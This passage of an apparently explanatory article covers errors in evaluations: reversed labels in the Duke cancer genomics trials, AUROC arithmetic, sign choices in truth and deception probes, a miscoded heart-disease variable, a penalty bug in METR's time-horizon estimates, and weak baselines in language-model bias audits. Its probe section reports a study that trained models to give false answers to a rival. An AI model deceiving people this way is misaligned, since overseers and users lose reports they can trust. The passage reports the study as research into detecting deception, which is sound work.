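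Meanwhile, Duke had begun three clinical trials that used the models to choose patients' drugs. The trials enrolled 127 patients, 56 with breast cancer and 71 with lung cancer, according to the Institute of Medicine's official review, *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). University leaders at first thought the criticism was a dispute about obscure statistical methods. They suspended the trials in October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes published their paper and the National Cancer Institute (NCI) raised concerns.

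Duke asked two outside statisticians to investigate. They called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find a description detailed enough to replicate the results. During their review, Baggerly found that all the samples in a newly posted validation set had the wrong labels. Duke withheld his report from the statisticians at Nevins's request, and the trials resumed in early 2010.

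The NCI then tried to reproduce the cisplatin test and failed. William Barry, a Duke statistician, found that the drug measurements supplied to the NCI differed from the original ones. The test's predictions were associated with the supplied values but not with the correct ones. Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010 and had ended all three by February 2011. Journals retracted the main papers between November 2010 and March 2011.

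Some of these errors were deliberate. In *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had reversed the recorded responses of 24 of 133 breast cancer patients to improve a model's accuracy. Twelve were reversed in each direction, so the totals stayed at 34 responders and 99 non-responders. The model appeared to work on the altered data but not on the real data. The office also concluded that Potti had switched the outcomes of 46 of 89 samples for another model. He neither admitted nor denied the findings. The notice does not mention the row shift or the pemetrexed labels, which may have been ordinary mistakes.

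### The mathematics of reversal

If an error swaps every label, each pair of a positive and a negative case that the score had ranked correctly now counts as wrong, so an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. Few analysts would overlook an AUROC of 0.1 where the correct value was 0.9.

A partial reversal is harder to notice. Suppose that positives and negatives are equally common, and an error swaps the labels of a random fraction q of each. Take one case labelled positive and one labelled negative:

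| Labels in the pair | Probability | Chance that the "positive" case scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − q)² | A |
| One wrong | 2q(1 − q) | 0.5 |
| Both wrong | q² | 1 − A |

If exactly one label is wrong, both cases really belong to the same class, so neither is more likely to score higher. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) uses the same breakdown to study errors in labels for language-model answers. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

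observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2q)(A − 0.5).

With A = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the three rows contribute 0.729, 0.09 and 0.001, for a total AUROC of 0.82, which looks like an ordinary result for a slightly weaker method. The AUROC falls to 0.66 at q = 0.3, and at q = 0.5 it is 0.5 however good the method is.

This formula covers only random errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives an equivalent result for the average case and warns that the worst case is much more serious. For example, if a model ranks the 133 breast cancer patients at random, swapping the labels of the 12 lowest-scoring responders and the 12 highest-scoring non-responders raises the expected AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.86.

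A partial reversal can also go unnoticed in reward models, which learn from pairs of replies labelled "chosen" and "rejected". In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers deliberately swapped these labels in a standard dataset. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies fell by half only after they had swapped about 16% of the pairs for one model and 33% for another. When they swapped half the pairs, so that the labels held no information about preference, longer replies tended to score higher.

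### Why a score below chance needs an explanation

With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, a useless score has an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time, so a result of 0.2 is unlikely to be bad luck. The score carries information about the labels but tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. Somebody may have reversed the labels or the sign of the score, or information may have leaked between training and test data, as with the paired replies that pushed one of Kirin's probes down to 21.75% accuracy.

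Replacing 0.2 with 0.8 does not fix the underlying error. If the labels were reversed, 0.8 is the right number for that dataset, but the fault is still in the code, and a monitor built with that code might flag all the wrong cases. If the cause was leakage, both numbers are artifacts. A program that always reports the larger of A and 1 − A hides both problems. It also inflates the scores of useless methods, which would average about 0.53 instead of 0.5 with 100 cases of each kind.

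The Duke papers include a case where flipping the score would have misled people. The published AUROC for predicting response to the drug cyclophosphamide was 0.943, but when Baggerly and Coombes rebuilt the predictions as closely as they could, they got 0.348. Flipping the score would raise this to 0.652, which looks like a modest success. But cyclophosphamide has no direct effect on cell lines, because the body has to convert it into its active form. The "sensitive" and "resistant" lines did not differ in their response to it, so the model had nothing relevant to learn from them.

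Confirming that the reversed score gives exactly 1 − A does not help either. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), a study of a cryptocurrency platform, ran this check and got 0.5358, as expected from an original score of 0.4642. The paper notes that this tests the calculation, not whether the probabilities are reversed.

### Flipped signs in language models

An early case in language models occurred in 2019, when OpenAI was training a model to write text with positive sentiment. The training rewarded positive text and penalised the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text with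 negative sentiment. A fluency test would have missed the error, though anyone who read the output could have noticed it.

For some probes, no sign is correct until somebody chooses one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to look for truth in a model's activations without labelled examples. Each question appears twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true. Training minimises

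(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss, 0.01, as one that answers 0.1 and 0.9. So training can find a direction that separates true from false, but it can't determine which end is "true".

Researchers use external labels to choose the sign. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) explains that the original method picks whichever direction gives an accuracy above 0.5. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reverses a probe if its AUROC is below 0.5 on a labelled validation set. This is legitimate because the researchers state the rule and don't use the test data to choose the sign.

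A sign chosen on one dataset may still be wrong on others. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of lie detection, points out that flipping a direction because it scores below 0.5 on one dataset also flips it for every other dataset. A direction that scores 0.4 on that dataset and 0.8 on four others would score 0.2 on those four after the flip.

A probe can also score far below chance without any error in the code. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give always match, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them, although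 the first score might suggest that the model had hidden it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit. Flipping the first probe would raise its AUROC on rival trials to 0.994 but would presumably make it wrong on ally trials.

### A reversed label in heart disease data

Few teams have published a reversal in a language-model evaluation. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports one in a test where a judge compares research ideas from two models, once in each order. In 65 of the reversed tasks, the pipeline had not swapped the ideas. If a program interprets those verdicts as though the ideas had been swapped, a judge that consistently prefers one idea will seem to contradict itself. The researchers found the fault and reran the tasks before the analysis, so it did not affect the published results.

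The best documented recent reversal affects an input rather than the labels. The UCI Heart Disease data, a standard teaching and benchmark set from the 1980s, give each patient a code for chest pain. According to the documentation, 1 means typical angina (the classic chest pain of heart disease) and 4 means no symptoms. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) shows that the codes are in the opposite order. A 1986 study of the same patients reported a coefficient of −1.10 for chest pain in its model of heart disease, but refitting the model to the stored codes gives +1.10. At the three other hospitals in the data, 93% to 96% of the patients coded as having no symptoms had all three defining features of typical angina.

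The error barely affects conventional models, because they learn from the data what each code predicts. A language model that reads the words "typical angina" relies on what it learned about the phrase in earlier training. Pattabhi gave three small models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Model | Chest pain left out | Documented labels | Corrected labels |
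|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.637 | 0.458 | 0.789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.626 | 0.542 | 0.779 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.638 | 0.673 | 0.795 |

With the documented labels, an evaluator would have concluded that Qwen can't diagnose heart disease from these facts and that information about chest pain makes its predictions worse. Flipping Qwen's score would give only 0.542, because one of the three inputs was reversed. Correcting the label had a much smaller effect when the models received all 13 measurements, adding 0.077 to Llama's score, 0.016 to Qwen's and 0.002 to Phi's. Pattabhi did not test larger models or data from the other hospitals.

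The error also misled people. Pattabhi examined papers that interpret models of these data and found 32 that said whether a named type of chest pain raises or lowers the risk. In 25 of them the direction was wrong, and 22 of these mistakes can be traced to the documentation. Nine of those 22 papers gave a medical reason for the wrong direction, such as that many severe heart conditions cause few symptoms. Claude first classified the papers and Pattabhi reviewed the results, so the exact counts are less certain than the reversal itself.

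### Checking the direction

The nine medical explanations show how easy it is to find a reason for either sign after seeing the result, so an analyst should write down the expected sign beforehand.

To check a deception probe, an auditor could collect five plainly honest and five plainly deceptive transcripts and record that the deceptive ones should score higher. The auditor then runs them through the whole pipeline, including the step that assigns the labels, and compares the scores in five separate pairs, each with one honest and one deceptive transcript. If the probe's true AUROC is 0.9 and its sign is reversed, the chance that most pairs come out in the expected order is below 1%. If most pairs are in the reverse order, the auditor should look for the cause before changing any sign.

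The data often include known cases. At Duke, the cell line NCI/ADR-RES could have served as one if the file had kept the cell lines' names. Baggerly and Coombes blame many such mix-ups on data becoming separated from their descriptions, for example when 0 and 1 replace "sensitive" and "resistant". Their group now keeps names attached to rows and columns throughout an analysis.

A second reward model can serve as a rough check on the labels in preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used one on several public datasets and found a noticeable number of pairs in which the rejected reply scored higher than the chosen one. Either the label or the reward model could be wrong in such pairs, so a person still has to read them.

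Checking a few known cases will reveal a complete reversal but can easily miss a partial one. To find a partial reversal, the auditor has to compare individual labels with their source. The real responses of the 133 breast cancer patients were on record at MD Anderson, which had run the trial. A random check of ten patients would have had an 87% chance of including at least one of the 24 whose labels were reversed.

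## A penalty term left in the estimate of AI time horizons

An evaluation pipeline can run every task and score every attempt correctly, but still introduce an error when it converts the scores into a headline number. This happened at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its chart of "time horizons" is among the most cited evidence of how fast AI is improving.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours.

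### From task results to a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a version of the test with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and, for each task, takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If it has no usable human time for a task, an expert estimates one. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or fail.

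Alexander Barry sets out the calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note for METR. The chance that a model succeeds at a task of length t is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

If t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 would succeed at 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

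For each model separately, the program looks for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It does this by maximising the weighted log-likelihood,

Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)),

where the sum runs over the tasks and S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as three tasks instead of nine.

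METR also reports an 80% horizon, which it gets by setting p to 0.8 and solving for t:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope, β. With h = 12 hours, it is 1 hour 11 minutes if β is 0.6 and 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

### What the penalty did to the curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program maximised a different quantity:

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

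Statisticians call a term like this regularisation and often use one deliberately to stop a model with many parameters from fitting noise. METR's curve has only two parameters, and the penalty pulled β toward zero, the value at which a task's length would make no difference to success. Barry calls the term a mistake and writes that a pull toward zero was "not well motivated".

The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, and its effect on the 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was. For example, suppose a test has equal numbers of 15-minute and 4-hour tasks. Without a penalty, the curve passes exactly through both success rates, because it has two parameters and there are only two task lengths. In this example, the penalty is just strong enough to move each predicted rate by one percentage point.

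| Invented model | Success on 15-minute and 4-hour tasks | Predicted with the penalty | β, without and with the penalty | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95%, 65% | 94%, 66% | 0.84 → 0.75 | 8.4 → 9.7 hours | 96 → 92 minutes |
| Middling | 75%, 25% | 74%, 26% | 0.79 → 0.75 | 60 → 60 minutes | 10.4 → 9.6 minutes |
| Weak | 35%, 5% | 34%, 6% | 0.84 → 0.75 | 7.2 → 6.2 minutes | 82 → 59 seconds |

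The penalty contains β but not h, so the program can move the curve left or right without increasing the penalty. The best position always makes the average predicted success equal the average observed success. In the first row, that average is 80% both with and without the penalty. A flatter curve therefore has to pivot somewhere in the middle of the data. The strong model still succeeds more than half the time at that pivot, so the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The weak model is already below 50% there, so its flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

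The mistake was harder to notice because the penalised curve still predicts the right number of successes overall and, in this example, misses each observed rate by only one percentage point. Testing the program on a simulated model with a known horizon would have exposed the mistake, because the program would have returned 9.7 hours for a model whose true horizon was 8.4 hours.

In METR's real data, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models and more on their 80% horizons. METR first put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, the news site Aigazine reported at the time. The corrected figure is 11 hours 59 minutes, 17% less. METR's program still contains the penalty, but with C set to 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

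METR announced the fix in one line of the update log on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates. Barry explained the fix later that month but did not say who had noticed the mistake or how. He wrote that the mistake had come to matter because, as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure, few hard tasks are left to constrain the far end of the curve, and the result depends more on the analyst's choices.

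### Larger changes that are matters of judgement

After finding one mistake, Barry looked for others and refitted the data under different assumptions. Several reasonable alternatives changed the result for Claude Opus 4.6 more than the mistake had.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference from the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | about 14.5 hours | +21% |
| Corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes | |
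| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes | −30% |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | −36% |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | −40% |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | −55% |

The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep curve might give a one-minute task a 99.9% chance of success. A failure there lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 3.0 if the curve had predicted 95%. The program reduces such losses by fitting a shallower curve, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon, as the penalty did. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes could only improve its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Curves that allow for occasional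 failures on easy tasks lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by more, almost entirely because of the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. The model succeeded in every attempt at one of these tasks, whereas its predecessor had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects the drop occurred because a handful of tasks can change the result so much.

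Barry is least sure about how he handles noise in the task lengths. He estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks listed as longest are therefore more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this effect, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this method implies that doubling the noise (in variance) would raise the horizon by about 56% on average. But the change ranged from zero to 150% in individual simulations, so the adjusted horizon is only a rough guide.

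The size of its effect therefore doesn't distinguish the mistake from the other choices. METR intended to find the most probable curve, but its program found a different one, and METR corrected the error once it knew. An analyst can give reasons for including public tasks or using a logistic curve, and METR has kept both.

Barry tried pulling each model's slope toward the average slope instead of toward zero. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as he strengthened the pull, and were best when all models shared a single slope. So a penalty on the slope could have been a good choice if it had pulled toward the average. The correction restored the method METR had meant to use, but the shared slope predicted better. The original estimate of 14.5 hours was about six hours higher than the shared-slope estimate, and the mistake accounts for only two and a half of those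 hours.

### Why the correction stayed inside the interval

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which randomly draws task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each new sample. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks.

Before the correction, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The point estimates from before and after the correction both lie well inside each interval. The upper limit fell by a third, about twice the percentage change in the point estimate.

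The interval did not account for the mistake, because every bootstrap fit included the same penalty. It was wide enough to contain the corrected figure only because the suite has so few long tasks. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, none takes longer than 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for just five of them. With several hundred long tasks, the interval might have been narrow enough to exclude the correct value, as in the dosage audit with 10,000 questions.

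Before the correction, METR had already warned against reading the figures closely. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, which METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote that the true value could typically be about twice or half the estimate, with greater uncertainty for the newest models. He also wrote that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. By that standard, a careful reader should not have relied on anything the mistake changed, but it inflated a record that news sites reported to the nearest half hour.

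### What it did to claims about the pace of progress

The mistake raised the estimated horizons of the newest models and lowered those of the oldest, so it made progress look faster than it was. Before the correction, METR had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The correction has little effect on such estimates, as a calculation with two models shows. METR had estimated the time horizon of the first GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Growth from 3.5 minutes to the uncorrected 14.5 hours in February 2026 is about 8.0 doublings in 1,059 days, or one every 133 days. With the corrected figure of 12 hours, it is 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. If the correction also raised GPT-4's horizon by 15%, as it would for the weak model in the invented example, the doubling time would be about 142 days.

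The correction hardly changed forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Two days after the correction, she used the new 12-hour figure and still concluded that her forecast had been much too low. She now guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She also pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, which is evidence that doesn't depend on any fitted curve.

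### Outside critiques and METR's replies

Even after the correction, METR's formula still implied that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look equally large on METR's chart.

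Their curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope model did, and the shared-slope model beat METR's method on 11 of 12 measures. For some older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's intervals, so the assumption is a more serious problem for those models than the penalty was for the newest ones. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Barry had already called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model, and had listed separate difficulty estimates among the changes he had not yet tried.

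In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times instead. METR averages only the successful attempts. Accounting for failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's adjustment for noise lowers those of the newest models. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all horizons by the same factor does not affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would, and this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

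Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and the sample of people who did them small and biased. METR largely accepts the first point. It writes that its tasks are "much cleaner" than real work, and that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. On the human sample, METR answers that its contractors average about five years of relevant experience, but acknowledges that they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project would.

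### The method at the end of 2026

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR results, with a section of robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

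*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the suite METR was using when it made the correction.

The dispute is now about how far such figures apply outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style 80% horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a separate index of model capabilities, so part of the gap may come from that conversion and not from METR's measurements.

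## Bias audits that find bias without it

The penalty in METR's program was a coding mistake. A bias audit can produce a false finding even when its code works as intended, if the auditor compares the result with the wrong baseline or treats it as more certain than it is.

The usual bias audit changes only one detail of a prompt, a method researchers call counterfactual prompting. For example, an auditor might take a description of a woman whose arms hurt, replace the female words with male ones, and ask the model whether the patient in each version should see a doctor. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes. Since only the patient's gender differs, a flip rate of 15% seems to show that gender affects 15% of the model's answers.

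### Edits that should not matter

Changing a patient's gender in a text also changes its wording, and models react to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that an auditor can learn little from how often this edit flips a model's answer without knowing how often irrelevant edits do.

They tested this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender matters clinically. In one version of each question, they swapped all the gendered words. In the other, GPT-5.2 reworded one randomly chosen sentence without changing its meaning, altering about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. The two models tested are small versions of DeepSeek-R1.

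| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after rewording | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

On the smaller model, the gender swap flipped about 137 answers and the rewording about 130, so an auditor has no good evidence that gender itself matters. On the larger model, the gender swap flipped about 13 more answers than the rewording did. Yang and colleagues leave this second result out of their abstract, but it is also weak, because correcting for the four tests they ran on these data would raise both of the larger model's p-values above 0.05.

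Rewording a sentence changes the smaller model's diagnosis in one case out of seven, which is still a serious problem for patients. But it is a different problem from gender bias, and training the model to ignore gender would probably not prevent most of these changes.

The irrelevant edit should also change about as much text as the edit being tested. In another experiment, the flip rate for one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens grew from 5% to 60%. An auditor could therefore miss a real bias by comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavily reworded text, or find a false one by comparing a full rewrite with a single added sentence.

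### Five of 120 tests

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a 2025 study that reported that edits to gender and style influence models more than they influence human experts. It uses 100 patient descriptions and three yes/no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add hesitant phrases like "I think", or add colourful language like "really".

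With two Llama models and five ways of measuring change, this made 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 tests against the rewording baseline. Yang and colleagues ran the tests in groups of 12, so they required a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Five tests passed, and all of them concerned colourful language on the smaller model rather than gender.

Even those five need some caution, because GPT-5.2 could not always produce a neutral rewording as large as the colourful rewrite, which often changed more than half of the text. The typical shortfall was only 1.2 percentage points, so Yang and colleagues doubt that it explains the effect.

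A simpler baseline is to run the unchanged prompt several times and see how much the answers vary by chance. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than this variation. These included gender swaps on two questions with the larger model. In 12 of the 14, the edit had no more effect than rewording did. An auditor using only the simpler baseline would have reported a gender effect.

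Two other published audits gave similar results. Q-Pain tests whether models deny pain treatment to some racial groups more than others. Yang and colleagues repeated it on the old model GPT-2 Large and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, but in four of those five, rewording also had a significant effect. This evidence is weaker than that for MedPerturb, because two significant effects can still differ in size. They also compared the two effects directly in a regression on the same data, and found no significant effect of race beyond that of rewording in GPT-2 or in two newer models.

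DiscrimEval covers 70 high-stakes decisions about people. The raw effects of race, gender and age were as large as 1.00 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts significantly exceeded the effect of rewording. The noise must be large for an effect of that size to miss significance, so the result is poor evidence that the models are fair. It also doesn't contradict the original study, which tested Claude 2.0.

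### What counting flips leaves out

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% before an edit and 85% after it. The answer is the same, so the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the full distributions of answers. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In this example it is about 0.02. The auditor calculates it for each prompt, once for the gender swap and once for the rewording, and tests whether the first is larger on average.

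In many simulations with an effect of known size, this measure detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them little more often than it raised false alarms. The difference was greatest when nearly all answers were the same. The smaller Llama model, for instance, classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources, so few of its answers were close to flipping.

Neither measure records the direction of a change. For example, rewording 100 descriptions of men might turn 7 answers from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" and 7 the other way, while changing the men to women might turn 14 answers to "stay at home" and none the other way. The flip rate is 14% in both cases, but only the second pattern is a bias against women. None of the five measures in the MedPerturb tests would show whom the changes favoured, so those tests are not good evidence against such a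 bias.

To measure direction, Yang and colleagues used regression on a task where they expected bias. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, with p-values far below any usual threshold. A shift of that size would turn an even chance into 38%. Yet on the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did, because the models were so sure of most answers that the shift rarely changed them. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect in the smaller model was no longer significant when measured by flip rate (p = 0.093), but it was when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (p = 0.00002).

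This method needs the model's probabilities for each answer. Developers of closed models such as Claude don't provide them, so an outside auditor would have to estimate them from many repeated runs.

### Scores that reach the end of the scale

Many audits collect ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, and often analyse them with a difference-in-differences, the change in one group minus the change in another. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of how well models provide emotional companionship, uses this method to check whether a judge model favours models from its own company.

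For each conversation, the calculation subtracts the other judges' average score from the judge's score. It averages these differences separately for models from the judge's own company and models unrelated to any of the judges, then subtracts the second average from the first. A positive result counts as self-preference. With GPT-5.1 as judge, the result was +0.169 in English and +0.263 in Chinese, even after excluding its ratings of itself.

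Subtracting the other judges' scores is supposed to cancel differences in quality. It does so only if a generous judge adds the same number of points to weak and strong answers, which is impossible near the top of a scale. Take a judge who would give every answer two points more than the others do, on a scale that ends at 10:

| Models being judged | Other judges' score | This judge's score without a limit | Score recorded | Apparent generosity |
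|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the judge's company | 6 | 8 | 8 | +2 |
| Unrelated | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10 | +0.5 |

The audit reports a self-preference of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, although the judge treated all models alike. If the company's models had been the stronger ones, the result would have been −1.5, and the judge would have seemed biased against them.

The same arithmetic affects audits of combined attributes. If a neutral applicant gets 7 and each of two attributes adds 2 points, an applicant with both should get 11 but receives 10, the highest possible score. The missing point looks like a penalty for having both attributes. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of such audits, acknowledges that the combinations it flags can include effects of this kind near either end of the scale.

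*CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether models encourage one-sided emotional attachment, documents a case where two judges used the bottom of a scale differently. It compares conversations that invite such behavior with control conversations. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.289. The second rarely gave a zero, even to replies that kept a proper distance, and averaged 1.207 for the controls. In 7 of 24 comparisons, the treatment effect had different signs under the two judges. Both ranked the models almost identically, so *CoMPASS* relies on the ranking and treats the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

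*CoMPASS* attributes the pattern to a floor effect, but that can't fully explain the reversed signs. If every reply in the treatment group deserved at least as high a score as its control, raising all the zeros could eliminate the difference but not make it negative. The second judge also seems to have applied one clause of the scoring rules too widely, which could account for the rest.

### Checking for a ceiling

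The simplest check is to leave out items scored near the limit of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether earlier scores influence a judge and reports that scores fell. The drop could have been an artifact, because a score close to 5 out of 5 has little room to move except down. But scores away from the ceiling also fell, by 0.227 points on average (95% interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling alone does not explain the drop.

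Another check is to repeat the calculation on other scales. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on easy test items but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The difference between the two gains, about 36 percentage points, was still clearly positive in log-odds and as a share of the remaining errors, two scales that give more weight to gains near 100%. However, the share of the gain on easy items that failed to carry over to real data ranged from 60% to 80%, depending on the scale. Rescaling the scores afterwards also can't recover the scores above 10 that a judge would have given if the scale had allowed them.

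Ranking answers instead of scoring them avoids the problem of generous and strict judges, because a judge that adds two points to every answer leaves the order unchanged. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical answers, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it, and the effect was significant for all eight. This is much better evidence of self-preference than a gap in points, but ranks have a limit too, because a judge can't move its own answer up if the other judges already rank it first.

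In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, the judges initially appeared to show self-preference, but two of them gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. Excluding those two and accounting for quality left no significant self-preference on any part of the rating. The remaining judges still differed a good deal, so an average near zero doesn't show that each was impartial.

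### Ten versions of one question

An auditor who wants more data can write several versions of each item, for example the same job application under ten names. The answers to those versions tend to resemble one another. Let s² be the variance of a single answer and r the correlation between two answers to the same item. The average of m such answers has a variance of

(s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

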